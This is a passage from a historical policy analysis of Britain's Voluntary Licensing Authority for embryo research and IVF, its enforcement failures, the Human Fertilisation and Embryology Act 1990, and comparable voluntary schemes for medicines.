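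The remaining explanation is that practitioners agreed with the rules. Lord Ennals, who supported the research, told the Lords in January 1988 that scientists had shown "a deep sense of responsibility" under the voluntary system. But few respondents to the government's consultation thought voluntary control was enough. Only 3 per cent preferred it, and 6 per cent wanted direct control by a minister.

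Clinics and researchers probably showed much of the restraint that Clarke praised in 1990 because they agreed with the rules. It was easy to agree not to attempt cloning, but harder to agree to a rule that would mean fewer pregnancies or less income.

Together, these pressures were much stronger for a university laboratory than for a private clinic. A laboratory could lose its funding, ethics approval and research programme, while a clinic mainly risked its reputation. There is little evidence that concern for reputation changed anyone's conduct.

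### Self-regulation under the threat of law

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the possibility that a government will intervene if a private arrangement fails. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. Once the agreements had prevented a law, that threat was weak. The two industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attributed to different market incentives.

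British embryologists never reached that second stage. Ministers kept saying that they would legislate, and in 1987 they promised Parliament a choice between allowing research and banning it. The VLA had therefore not removed the threat, and it operated for years before Parliament made that choice, the most important decision about its field. Compliance might have fallen if the government had announced that it was satisfied with voluntary licensing.

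But a credible threat does not always work. Niclas Meyer examined European intermodal transport, in which goods travel by more than one means, such as rail and road. The European Commission's threat to legislate was very credible, and public bodies had a good deal of control over the private process, but self-regulation failed to deliver what the theory predicted.

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of a scheme with no penalties of its own. The industry's trade association launched it after a deadly chemical accident in 1984 had damaged the industry's reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested two predictions about the programme. Supporters of such programmes expected membership to spread better environmental practice, while critics expected firms to join for the reputation and neglect the environmental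 work.

Lenox explained in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the study sampled 1,500 chemical companies and controlled for plant size and product type. He noted that the programme had few costs and no way to enforce its rules. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism could overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful self-regulatory institution, and that effective self-regulation was hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Georgia-Pacific, a member company, still considered the programme effective.

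King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that more successful programmes used pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often had outsiders check compliance. The VLA had the threat of regulation behind it and visited applicants, but it was hardly an outsider.

### When compliance pays

A simple condition brings these pressures together. A practitioner who cares only about gains and losses complies when

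$$C < p \times (L + q \times B)$$

Here *C* is the burden of complying, and *p* is the chance that a practitioner who does not comply is caught. *L* is what the practitioner personally loses when caught, such as a grant or the respect of colleagues. Being caught also raises the probability of a ban by *q*, and *B* is what the practitioner would lose under a ban.

The numbers in this example are invented.

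| | Grant-funded laboratory | Private clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of detection | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Personal loss if caught | 8 | 2 |
| Expected loss from a ban if caught | 1/10 × 40 = 4 | 1/10 × 40 = 4 |
| Expected loss from not complying | 1/2 × (8 + 4) = 6 | 1/2 × (2 + 4) = 3 |
| Result | Complies | Does not comply |

The grant and the threat of a legislated ban are together just enough to make the laboratory comply, but neither is enough alone. Without the possible ban, the laboratory's expected loss from not complying would fall to 4, which is less than it would lose by complying.

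Persuading the clinic is harder. The chance of detection would have to rise above five in six, or its personal loss if caught would have to rise from 2 to more than 6. The example also makes the generous assumption that a ban would harm the clinic as much as the laboratory. Under Powell's Bill, a clinic that only treated patients could have stayed open, and if the ban did it no harm, its expected loss from breaking the rules would be only 1.

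A clinic deciding whether to break the rules ignores most of the damage it could do, because other practitioners would bear it. Suppose there are 25 practitioners and each would lose 40 under a ban. An exposed breach that raises the probability of a ban by 10 percentage points then causes an expected loss of 100 across the field, of which the culprit bears 4. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the same difficulty. The whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts individual firms to free-ride. Nash points out in a study of environmental codes that firms can also enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association's work without joining it.

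Colleagues who fear a ban have a reason to restrain a reckless practitioner, but also to keep quiet about one, because a breach provokes Parliament only if it is exposed. If their silence reduced the chance of detection from one in two to one in three, the laboratory's expected loss would drop from 6 to 4 and it too would stop complying. A voluntary body that depends on the threat of legislation therefore needs its own means of finding breaches, because it cannot rely on the profession to report them.

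The condition leaves out conscience. A doctor who thinks a rule is right may make sacrifices to follow it even when nobody is watching, and this may be why many British practitioners kept to the guidelines. When a rule requires no sacrifice, as with the 14-day limit in the 1980s, even a practitioner with no conscience has no reason to break it. Violations were most likely in private clinics, over rules that lost them patients or money.

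## Where voluntary licensing of embryo work failed

The VLA had three problems that can make a voluntary licensing body fail. At least one practitioner defied its rules, some activities lay outside them, and it was too close to the people it licensed. Most of the documented trouble came from fertility treatment, although Parliament spent far more time debating embryo research.

### The limit on eggs and embryos

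The clearest case of defiance concerned the VLA's rule that a doctor could put no more than four eggs or embryos into a woman in one treatment. In 1987 a clinic at the Wellington Hospital in London briefly lost its licence because one of its doctors, Ian Craft, did not respect the limit, according to *Craft, Ian Logan (1937–2019)*, an obituary for the Royal College of Surgeons (Craig, 2019). Craig attributes the limit to the HFEA, but that body did not exist yet, and only the VLA was licensing clinics at the time.

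Doctors transferred several embryos at once because most embryos fail to implant. To take invented numbers, suppose that each embryo has a one in ten chance of implanting, whatever happens to the others. The chance that at least one of *n* embryos implants is then

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

which is 34 per cent for four embryos and 57 per cent for eight. The chance of triplets or more rises from 0.4 per cent to 3.8 per cent. Doubling the number makes a baby considerably more likely, and makes a high-risk pregnancy about ten times as likely.

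Many couples would have accepted that risk. Jo Richardson told the Commons that three of her constituents had remortgaged their houses to pay for private treatment (Hansard (1988)). People who can afford only one or two attempts want each to have the best chance, and a clinic that stopped at four would disappoint some of them, so clinics had a reason to exceed this limit that they did not have with the 14-day limit.

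Craft had little reason to give way. He had left the National Health Service in 1985, frustrated by cuts to his funding, and joined what Craig describes as the world's biggest IVF clinic. He argued vehemently against limits on the number of embryos, and his motto was supposedly that everyone who wants a child should have one.

Craft also fell out with colleagues over egg donors whom the patient knew. The VLA allowed known donors in exceptional circumstances, as he recalled in Progress Educational Trust's *What price a baby at any age*, and other doctors criticised him in the media for using them. He could claim to be within this rule, since people can disagree about what is exceptional, whereas a limit of four leaves much less room for argument. In the same article he accepted that a specialist should work within "a sensible framework of guidelines", but under a voluntary scheme each doctor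 can decide which guidelines are sensible.

The VLA could do nothing to prevent the next transfer except withdraw its approval. Craig does not explain why the clinic got its licence back so soon. Craft may have agreed to keep to four, or the authority may have preferred to keep a large clinic in the scheme on poor terms rather than lose it. There is no good evidence that the clinic changed its practice.

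The dispute did not keep Craft out of the licensing system for long. By Craig's account, Craft became the first gynaecologist licensed to inject sperm directly into an egg in 1990. That licence presumably came from the same authority, because its statutory successor took over only in 1991.

An obituary written three decades later is weak evidence, but it fits what people said at the time. When Richardson told MPs in February 1988 that the profession could not control some of its members, she was speaking specifically about IVF, and she defended embryo research later in the same speech. Montgomery, writing after the 1990 Act about the VLA's difficulties, also referred to "practitioners" in the plural, and neither of them named a clinic.

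The VLA's limit was lax by later standards as well as hard to enforce. Even if every clinic had complied, many women would still have carried twins or triplets, since the limit allowed quadruplets. The multiple birth rate in British IVF was 28 per cent in 1991, the year the voluntary scheme ended, and 6 per cent in 2019, according to the HFEA's *Multiple births in fertility treatment 2019*. A few defiant clinics are unlikely to account for the 1991 rate.

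A voluntary body probably could not have imposed a one-embryo rule on private clinics in 1987, but legal powers did not solve the problem quickly either. The HFEA dates its restrictions on transferring three embryos to 2003 and its policy of transferring one at a time to 2007, twelve and sixteen years after statutory licensing began.

### GIFT and donor insemination

The VLA's licensing did not cover some treatments. In gamete intrafallopian transfer (GIFT), a doctor collects a woman's eggs and places them in her fallopian tubes with sperm. Any fertilisation happens inside her body, so there is never an embryo in the laboratory. Craft was responsible for Britain's first GIFT babies, in 1986, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The death of an IVF legend*.

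The VLA's limit covered eggs as well as embryos, and its annual reports included data on multiple pregnancies after GIFT. George Pinker, the president of the RCOG, wrote in June 1990 that the college had relied on the authority to issue guidelines to members who provided IVF and GIFT (Hansard's *Multiple Pregnancy Resulting from Infertility Treatment*). But the licences that ministers described were for IVF and for research projects. A clinic that offered only GIFT had access to the guidelines, but there was apparently no licence it could apply for or lose.

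The government did not know how many such clinics there were. In October 1990 the MP Dafydd Wigley asked how many clinics offered GIFT without IVF, and how many twins, triplets and larger multiple pregnancies had resulted. Virginia Bottomley, the health minister, replied that the information was "not available centrally" (Hansard (1990)). When he asked again in 1991 for the number of clinics in England, she gave the same answer and referred him to the authority's next annual report (Hansard's *Pregnancy services*).

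Donor insemination, in which a doctor uses a donor's sperm to make a woman pregnant without IVF, was a larger gap in the VLA's scheme. Lord Skelmersdale told the Lords in January 1988 that between 1,500 and 2,000 children a year were thought to be born this way (Hansard). That estimate exceeds the 956 British live births in 1988 from IVF, which the VLA did license.

The number of applicants for statutory licences also suggests the gap was large. The VLA's 1991 report listed 50 licensed treatment centres, but 157 centres applied for licences under the 1990 Act, according to The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992). Donor insemination clinics probably made up much of the difference, because the Act covered treatment with donated eggs or sperm.

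The Independent also reported that the new authority had closed a clinic for using fresh sperm without testing the donors for HIV, though the newspaper later appended a correction to the article, so its details need some caution. The VLA was created in response to a dispute over research and the moral status of the embryo, which has nothing to do with infection through donated sperm, so it was badly placed to notice that risk.

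### What Parliament decided about GIFT

In May 1990, MPs on the committee examining the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill proposed bringing GIFT under the new statutory authority. They worried that transferring too many eggs could result in triplets or more, just as transferring too many embryos could in IVF. The committee rejected the amendment after a lengthy debate.

Bottomley explained the government's objection to licensing GIFT in a letter to Pinker. Drugs that make a woman release several eggs can cause multiple pregnancies without either IVF or GIFT. If the risk of triplets justified licensing GIFT, she argued, it would also justify licensing those drugs, and the state would be on a "slippery slope" towards regulating medical practice in general. Pinker agreed, and added that rules based on current practice might hold back treatments still developing (Hansard).

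Her argument was consistent with the Bill's purpose, which was to control embryos outside the body and the use of donated eggs and sperm. But in GIFT, as in IVF, the doctor chooses how many eggs or embryos to put back, so a limit on that number is easy to state and check. With fertility drugs alone, the doctor has less control over how many eggs the woman releases. Parliament could therefore have licensed GIFT without licensing every fertility drug.

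The full House returned to the question on 20 June, when MPs had several options before them (Hansard (1990)).

| Proposal | Effect on a clinic offering GIFT |
|---|---|
| Amendment 23 | It would have to notify the authority and promise to supply information every year |
| Amendment 24 | The authority could require it to apply for a licence if there was cause for concern, and stop it taking new patients until it had one |
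| Government amendments | No licence for now, but ministers could require one later through regulations that Parliament would have to approve |

The debate was short and so noisy that the Deputy Speaker and an MP sitting near Bottomley could not hear her properly. Bottomley told the House that the RCOG and others felt strongly that the Bill's full controls should not apply to GIFT. She also said that statutory control of any medical technique was unprecedented. Maria Fyfe, speaking for Labour, was accepting the minister's assurance when the allotted time ran out at seven o'clock, and the House agreed to the government's main amendment.

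Baroness Hooper confirmed in July that GIFT would need a licence only if it used donated eggs or sperm (Hansard). Ministers could extend licensing to other cases later, and the authority could offer guidance on GIFT in its code of practice.

The RCOG promised that, once the Bill became law, it would issue its members guidelines on counselling, fertility drugs and the number of eggs to transfer. Most GIFT patients therefore remained under voluntary professional guidance after the Act. Amendment 23 would have improved on this modestly by producing the figures that Wigley kept asking for, though it would not have let anyone refuse a clinic.

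A doctor could now need a licence to transfer four embryos but not to transfer four eggs, although either procedure could result in quadruplets. Parliament had copied the VLA's boundary, which depended on whether an embryo was involved, because most of the argument had been about embryos.

### The charge that the professions licensed themselves

Opponents of embryo research also objected to who was doing the licensing. In February 1988, Sir Bernard Braine complained to the Commons that the MRC was monitoring the work on a voluntary basis, with no statutory watchdog. He compared this with experiments on animals, for which a 1986 Act made the Home Secretary responsible (Hansard). No minister had to answer to Parliament in this way for the VLA's decisions.

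Braine expected a statutory authority to have the same weakness. "Who then will regulate that body?" he asked. Another Conservative, Ann Winterton, wanted an assurance that the authority's medical and scientific members would not all favour embryo research.

The charge fairly described how the VLA came about. In the Lords debate of January 1988, the Archbishop of York said the idea had come from an MRC ethics committee he sat on, originally set up to advise the MRC on research grants. In the same debate, Earl Jellicoe, the MRC's chairman, declared his interest and argued for allowing the research, though he said he was giving his personal views (Hansard).

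Defenders of the VLA could cite its lay members and annual reports. Lord Meston told the Lords that the system seemed to work well and that there was no need for more serious restriction. Lord Ennals praised the scientists but thought the public still needed the assurance of a statutory body.

The lay members are the weaker half of this defence. People such as Sir Cecil Clothier, a former ombudsman, were presumably capable of asking awkward questions, but the lay members were a minority, and the sponsors had chosen nearly all of them.

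Publication is a better defence, because it lets outsiders check a decision without trusting the people who made it. Andrew Rowe, an MP who supported controlled embryo research, said it was fundamental to know what researchers were doing and how.

The VLA was much less open about treatment. In July 1990 Lord Kennet told the government that about five clinics had produced a baby in less than 6 per cent of treatments over three years, and that one "well-established centre" had managed less than 2 per cent in 1988, against a national average of 9.1 per cent (Hansard). Baroness Hooper did not dispute his figures. Because the VLA kept each clinic's results confidential, patients at the worst of these clinics could see that the VLA had approved it but not how rarely its treatments succeeded.

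The action against the Wellington clinic is evidence that the VLA did not simply protect doctors. However, Craft was already unpopular with some of his colleagues, and private clinics did not fund the VLA. Refusing a project funded by the MRC would be stronger evidence of independence, but the later agreement to destroy unsuccessful applications makes it very hard to establish whether the VLA ever did so.

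### Research, treatment and missing records

There is no comparable evidence of a laboratory defying the VLA. Laboratories had more to lose than private clinics, and the main limit on their work was easier to obey.

The statutory authority's first year gives some reason to doubt that all embryo research was up to standard. In 1992 its chairman, Colin Campbell, announced that it had refused licences at four centres because their standards fell too far short of its code. The Independent reported that two of the refusals were for clinics and two for research projects. The VLA, the authority's predecessor, may have approved those research projects, or they may have been new ones it had never seen.

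Gaps in the VLA's figures make its failures look smaller than they were. In June 1990 ministers had no figures for multiple pregnancies after IVF or GIFT in 1989, and for earlier years they relied on the authority's reports (Hansard 1990). Those reports covered only approved centres. A GIFT clinic that transferred eight eggs did not have to report the number or any resulting triplets. The few recorded breaches are therefore a minimum, and there is no sound way to estimate how many others there were.

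## What the 1990 Act took from the voluntary authority

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set up a scheme much like the VLA's, despite the VLA's failures with private clinics. Some of the similarity came from Warnock's report, which both drew on. The VLA may have mattered more for keeping embryo research going until Parliament was ready to permit it than as a model for the law.

### From consultation to statute

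In December 1986 the government asked for views on a statutory licensing authority, with Warnock's version as one option, although ministers had already consulted widely after her report. Peter Braude, in his talk for the Progress Educational Trust, attributed the second consultation to the government's need to be seen to be doing something. Montgomery suggests, more kindly, that ministers were reluctant to present their own proposals on matters of conscience.

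Most respondents wanted a statutory authority, and in November 1987 the government published a White Paper, a formal statement of the law it planned. The White Paper proposed two alternative clauses on research, one banning it and the other permitting projects that the authority had approved. Under either clause, the authority would license fertility treatment. MPs and peers would choose between the clauses in free votes, without instructions from their parties. Veitch called this "a neat sidestep" in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo*.

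Treatment licensing was therefore fairly safe, but the research that the VLA licensed might soon be a crime. Without waiting for the government, opponents in the all-party pro-life group backed a bill in the Lords in March 1989 that would have enacted only the ban on research, according to Hansard (1989).

The government introduced its Bill in the Lords that November with both versions of the research clause. On 8 February 1990, the date given in Hansard, peers voted by 234 to 80 to permit research. They also rejected a compromise from Lord Jakobovits that would have limited research to embryos left over from treatment.

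The Leader of the House then tabled amendments to take research out of the Bill, so that MPs would have the same choice. On 23 April they rejected the ban by 366 votes to 195, according to The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*. (That count probably includes the two tellers on each side, who do not normally appear in the totals.)

The Bill received Royal Assent on 1 November 1990. The prohibition on unlicensed embryo work took effect on 1 August 1991, when the HFEA replaced the VLA.

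### The two regimes compared

| | VLA | 1990 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on research | 14 days after fertilisation | Appearance of the primitive streak, or 14 days if sooner |
| Licences | Treatment; research | Treatment; storage; research |
| Purpose of research | A clinical aim, such as treating infertility | One of five listed purposes, which ministers could extend |
| Inspection | Normally a visit before the decision | Inspection before a first licence, then normally every year |
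| Members | 5 of 13 lay; sponsors nominated nearly all | Lay chair and lay majority; minister appoints all |
| Money | Sponsors, later with government help | Fees and government money |
| Duty to apply | None | Working without a licence is a crime |
| Records of treatment | Reports from approved centres | Compulsory register |
| Challenging a refusal | No known procedure | Rehearing, then the courts on a point of law |

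The Act took its 14-day limit from Warnock, but an American government advisory board had already proposed the limit in 1979, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*. Under the Act, no licence can authorise keeping an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared. The law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, counting from the day the eggs and sperm were mixed and excluding any time in the freezer.

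The VLA added some evidence that researchers would accept the limit. Kenneth Clarke told MPs on 2 April 1990 that researchers were "quite content" with it (Hansard, 1990), though no laboratory could yet have broken it.

The permitted purposes of research are more likely to have come from the VLA. As first printed, the Bill would have allowed research just to increase knowledge about how embryos are created and develop. By Montgomery's account, the final Act was narrower, listing infertility treatment, congenital disease, miscarriage, contraception and the detection of genetic abnormalities before implantation. These resemble the clinical aims the VLA required of applicants, and *Species Choice and Model Use* describes the medical bodies as having "prefigured regulation". But the VLA's sponsors also told Parliament directly what embryo research was good for, so the list could have come from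 them rather than from the VLA's guidelines.

Parliament rejected the VLA's model of membership. The chair and deputy chair of the new authority could not be doctors, embryo researchers or people who had funded such research. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members had to come from those groups. The VLA would not have met this requirement, because eight of the twelve people who sat with its chair in 1985 were doctors or scientists. Members also had to declare any interest in a licence and take no part in deciding on it.

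Parliament kept the regulator at a distance from ministers. When Ian Paisley, an MP from Northern Ireland, argued that the health secretary should answer for these decisions, Clarke replied that this would leave ministers permanently taking sides on medical and scientific questions.

No section of the Act transferred the VLA's staff, premises or licences. Some of its experience reached the government through Jennifer Gunning, its secretary until the summer of 1989. The Department of Health funded her survey of other countries' embryo laws, and Clarke recommended it to MPs during the debate.

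The Act's transitional arrangements did not favour clinics that had complied with the VLA. Ministers could treat existing work as licensed for a time if the person supervising it when the law took effect continued to do so. The VLA's approval was not required, so a clinic that had ignored the VLA could also have qualified. A government could encourage practitioners to join an interim scheme by offering its licence holders an easier transition, but the Act apparently made no such provision.

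### What only a law could add

The Act's most important addition was the duty to apply for a licence. Anyone who created, kept or used an embryo outside the body without one now faced up to two years in prison. The maximum was ten years for things that no licence could authorise, such as keeping an embryo past the time limit, placing one in an animal, or cloning by replacing an embryo's nucleus. Knowingly giving false information to get a licence was also an offence. In England and Wales, prosecutions required the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

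The HFEA could also act before a case reached court. A licence committee could suspend a licence at once, for up to three months at a time, if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a serious failing. With a magistrate's warrant, the authority's staff could enter a building by force, with police, and seize evidence. The Act made it a crime for a doctor to go on treating patients with IVF after losing his licence, as the Wellington clinic's doctor could have done in 1987.

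Only a law could have created the register in the form it took. Licensed centres had to supply details of treatments, donors and resulting children. From the age of 18, people could ask the authority whether the register showed that they might have a genetic parent other than their legal parents, or might be related to someone they planned to marry. A voluntary body could have kept such a list, but it could not have compelled clinics to contribute, and a list that left out some clinics could have wrongly reassured a couple who were half-siblings.

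The Act also gave practitioners rights. An applicant facing refusal was entitled to written reasons and had 28 days to ask to make their case. After a refusal, they could demand a rehearing by members of the authority who had not taken part in the first decision. They could then go to court only on a point of law, which Montgomery considered limited. These rights were still more than the VLA is known to have offered. A doctor who thought the VLA had treated him unfairly could carry on anyway, so he had less need of an appeal.

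### Whether the VLA made a permissive law possible

The case for the VLA's influence is about the outcome of the votes more than the details of the Act. It runs as follows:

1. Parliament would have banned embryo research if it had made the final decision in 1984 or 1985.
2. The VLA gave ministers a reason to postpone that decision.
3. Postponement changed the result.
4. The VLA's record was part of what persuaded MPs.

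There is good evidence that a ban was likely, since the Commons voted more than three to one for Enoch Powell's Bill in February 1985. But that vote is also evidence against the VLA's power to reassure anyone. According to archive papers that Theodosiou and Johnson list, newspapers had reported the plan to create the VLA about three weeks earlier, on 23 January.

It is harder to show that the VLA caused the postponement. The government consulted twice and then printed two opposite clauses in its Bill, so it was not in a hurry and might have waited until 1990 anyway. An interim scheme was still plainly useful to ministers. HFEA's *IVF regulation ensuring safe and ethical treatment* even says that responsibility "was delegated" to the voluntary body, though ministers had no licensing powers to delegate.

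Postponement almost certainly changed the result. Clarke told MPs that common ground had grown at each stage of the discussion, and the voting figures show a very large shift, though it may not be the one he meant.

| | For a ban | Against a ban | Total voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1985 | 238 | 66 | 304 |
| April 1990 | 195 | 366 | 561 |

The vote for a ban fell by 43, while the vote against it rose by 300. The 1985 vote is not strictly comparable with the later one, because it was on a backbencher's bill on a Friday and the 1987 general election had since replaced some MPs. Even so, MPs switching sides cannot account for most of the change. Supporters of research won mainly because far more of them turned up, including many who had stayed away in 1985 or had not yet been elected.

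This makes it harder to credit the VLA's record. An MP who had voted for Powell and later changed sides because the VLA had worked well would be good evidence. The politicians who praised it, such as Clarke and Jo Richardson, already supported research. The VLA may have reassured some MPs who had not voted before, but there is little evidence that it did.

Organised lobbying better explains the turnout. Braude and his colleagues began writing to MPs in November 1984, and a year later their lobby became a formal campaign group called Progress. It recruited disability charities, including MENCAP, and concentrated on preventing genetic disease. Theodosiou and Johnson found that a briefing it sent to every MP in January 1988 had five lines on IVF treatment and 28 on "preventing handicap".

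Progress and the VLA were not entirely separate, however. Two VLA members had lobbied for research, and the campaign could cite the VLA to answer the charge that scientists were out of control. Even if the campaign was what won the vote, the VLA might deserve some of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

Five days before the Commons vote, Robert Winston's team at the Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancy after genetic testing of an embryo. The team had used the test to avoid passing on a disease that affects boys. Winston believed the news had "decisively altered" opinion in Parliament. Braude also considers it a key factor, although he remembers the team announcing births. Theodosiou and Johnson date only the pregnancies to that week.

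The timing of the announcement helped, but the Lords had already voted for research by almost three to one about ten weeks earlier. The promise of such tests could explain that result, because supporters had been citing it since 1985. By 1989, three-quarters of the peers who spoke for research made significant reference to genetic disease, and half to infertility.

Winterton (1990), an opponent of embryo research, replied on 19 April in *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill*, a motion for other MPs to sign, that clinics could still test embryos under a treatment licence if Parliament banned research. Hansard records that Clarke agreed the existing test could continue, but said Winston would argue that he could never have developed it without research. That was the stronger argument, because MPs were also deciding whether anyone could develop the next test.

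The VLA's best claim to credit concerns human embryo testing. Doctors and scientists took it up seriously only in late 1986 and needed more than three years to achieve a pregnancy. A ban in 1985 would have stopped them, and a later bill might well have done the same if a laboratory had caused a scandal in those years. The research was already legal, but the VLA probably made such a scandal less likely and gave ministers a body to point to when asked who was in charge.

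The Warnock report's plan explains most of the 1990 Act's design, even if the Voluntary Licensing Authority had no influence on it. But the plan doesn't explain why Parliament voted for the Act, because Parliament had been hostile to the same plan in 1984.

*The embryo as moral work object* argues that creating the HFEA was crucial to getting the Act through, because it made research answerable to the public. If so, the prospect of legal control reassured MPs. A voluntary scheme could make that prospect more believable by showing that people could inspect laboratories and judge proposals. The VLA's weaknesses would have helped as well, since every doctor who defied it strengthened the case for a statute.

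The VLA therefore deserves modest credit for the permissive law. It helped research get through a dangerous period, and others then won the argument.

### Victoria and Germany

Clarke's survey of other countries included the Australian state of Victoria, which had already legislated, and West Germany, where a bill was well advanced. Neither had a national body like the VLA that licensed both clinics and laboratories.

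Victoria passed its Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act in 1984, the year Warnock reported. The Act prohibited fertilising eggs solely for research and required a standing committee's approval for experiments on embryos left over from treatment. In 1987 Victoria relaxed the law slightly to let scientists study eggs during the first day or so of fertilisation. The example fits the argument for waiting, because Victoria legislated before anyone could point to a successful embryo test, wrote a stricter law than Britain's and soon had to amend it.

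Delay gives supporters of a technology time to make their case, but they can still lose, as they did in Germany. The German Embryo Protection Act also dates from 1990, so German legislators had as long to think as British ones did, yet they made it a crime to create an embryo for anything except a pregnancy. Germany had some self-regulation too, since its doctors had professional guidelines on embryo research from 1985. But the country's history of Nazi medical crimes made politicians wary of any research that destroyed human life. Theodosiou and Johnson add that British campaigners' main argument, that testing an embryo was better than aborting a fetus, had less force in Catholic parts of Europe.

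The German law also shows the risk of banning things by statute without creating a body to interpret the ban. For years it was unclear whether doctors could legally test embryos for genetic disease. In 2005 and 2006 a Berlin gynaecologist tested embryos from three couples, then reported himself to the authorities to find out whether he had broken the law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided only in July 2010 that he had not, according to *Fighting in the legal grey area*. A British clinic could have applied to the HFEA for a licence, though this advantage came from Britain's statutory regulator rather than from the VLA.

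Two comparisons are too few to settle the question, especially when the countries differed in religion, history and the advice their governments received.

### Good rules or familiar ones

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the people it regulates at the public's expense. It can happen without bribery if a regulator depends on an industry for information, staff or money and gradually adopts the industry's view of what is reasonable. An interim scheme run by the professions adds another route, since legislators may write its rules into law simply because those rules already exist.

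The professions seem to have had most influence where the subject was technical and few MPs were paying attention. The clearest example is GIFT, which Parliament left outside the licensing scheme, as the VLA had and as the RCOG wanted. But Parliament wrote a stricter rule on membership, where the conflict of interest was obvious.

The VLA's vocabulary fared worse, especially its disputed word "pre-embryo". In 1987 an editorial in *Nature*, a journal that did not oppose the research, called this usage "a cop-out" and suggested that the government might ban it. First Things' *Opposing the political game spin the lexicon* (2009) quotes the passage with approval. *Arbitrary partitions of prenatal life* (1990) objected that such terms divided a continuous process into arbitrary phases and had no place in rigorous ethical debate.

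In July 1990 the VLA was still proposing to use the word "pre-embryo" on the consent forms that patients signed before researchers could use their embryos. Lord Kennet pointed out that the health department, the MRC and Warnock's committee had all avoided the word. Baroness Hooper answered that the wording was for the VLA to decide (Hansard, 1990). The wording mattered because patients deciding whether to donate ought to know that most people would call what they were donating an embryo.

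Parliament did not adopt the word "pre-embryo". The Act says "embryo" throughout, and a late change in the Lords extended its controls to an egg still being fertilised, a stage that lasts up to about 30 hours. Despite this apparent defeat, the professions got permission to do research on embryos up to 14 days old. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor (2012) argue that scientists and ethicists gradually gave up the term once it had served its purpose. It is just as likely that they dropped it because even sympathetic scientists disliked it and they no longer needed it once the law was clear.

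The 14-day limit came from a public inquiry, and both Houses debated the research at length before allowing it, so the professions did not get it into law unnoticed. The case that they shaped the law to suit themselves is stronger on smaller points such as GIFT. Those points matter because a statute is hard to change, whereas the VLA could have corrected a bad guideline at its next meeting. HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* notes that, apart from changes through regulations, Parliament has updated the Act only once, in 2008.

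### The 1994 motion against the HFEA

The complaint that the field was licensing itself continued after the VLA ended. Alton (1994) made three charges in *Reform Of The Human Fertilisation And Embryology Authority*, a Commons motion that 31 MPs signed and one later withdrew from. He alleged that none of the HFEA's 21 members believed in protecting embryos from destructive experiments, that some of its inspectors worked for hospitals with a direct financial interest in fertility treatment, and that the rules required half of its funding to come from licensing, which created "an intolerable system of financial inducements". David Alton had long opposed embryo research, but the charges deserve an answer on their merits.

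The health secretary had described the members as a "broad cross section of society", a claim the motion quotes in order to reject. The Act did guarantee a lay majority. Defenders could add that Parliament had voted to allow research, and that a member who thought all of it wrong would have to oppose every application. That would be a good reason not to give opponents control, but it is a poor reason to have none as members, since three members of Warnock's committee had dissented on research without preventing the others from reporting.

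Alton had a stronger case about the inspectors. The Act's rule on declaring interests covered members of the authority but did not mention inspectors. Staff who inspected premises had to be of suitable character and training, and outsiders could carry out inspections too. Someone employed by one clinic could therefore report on a competitor, and the Act did not require them to disclose their job. The practical defence is that few people outside fertility clinics knew enough to inspect one, and that inspectors only reported to a committee, which made the decision.

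The criticism about money was partly right. The HFEA kept an applicant's initial fee even if it refused the licence. But any additional fee was due only if it granted the licence, and a refused clinic would not return to pay for a renewal. The HFEA nevertheless turned down four centres in its first year.

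## Voluntary approval of medicines and pesticides by commercial firms

Drug and pesticide companies are a harder test of voluntary licensing than the small private clinics that gave the VLA most trouble, because they can lose years of research spending to a single refusal. In Britain, a committee without legal powers reviewed new medicines from 1964 to 1971, and government departments cleared new pesticides from 1957 to 1986 under an agreement with the trade. Parliament eventually replaced both schemes with statutory licensing.

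### The Dunlop Committee

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, came off the British market in December 1961. Social Audit reports that Richard Crossman, Labour's health spokesman, said in 1963 that the public "suddenly woke up" to the fact that a company could sell any drug, however badly tested, without satisfying an independent body.

In April 1963 the government accepted a plan from its medical advisers for a voluntary committee on drug safety. Two of the advisers, Sir Hugh Linstead and a Mr Grosset, dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not be enough. The government treated the scheme as interim from the start, replying that it was already reviewing the law, but that a bill on so large a subject would take time and drug safety should not wait for it (Hansard, 1963).

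Enoch Powell was minister of health at the time, as The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970) notes. He was more willing to leave toxicity tests to a committee of experts than he later was to leave embryo research to one.

The Committee on Safety of Drugs started work at the beginning of 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh physician. Its members were unpaid, and many were practising doctors, according to The Spectator's *Living with Drugs*. Health ministers appointed them, unlike the members of the VLA. The drug industry's two trade associations promised that their members would not test a new drug on patients, or sell it, against the committee's advice.

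A company first tested a new substance on animals, and often on healthy volunteers, on its own responsibility. Before a clinical trial in patients, the company sent its toxicity results to the committee, which advised whether the tests were adequate. After the trial, the company submitted the clinical results, and the committee advised whether they justified general release.

Once a drug was in use, doctors also reported side effects to the committee on yellow cards, which gave the system its name. This reporting was arguably the better answer to thalidomide. The Spectator argued that no control system of the time would have kept thalidomide off the market, because nobody was testing drugs for harm to the fetus. Doctors' reports could reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for, though only after it had hurt someone.

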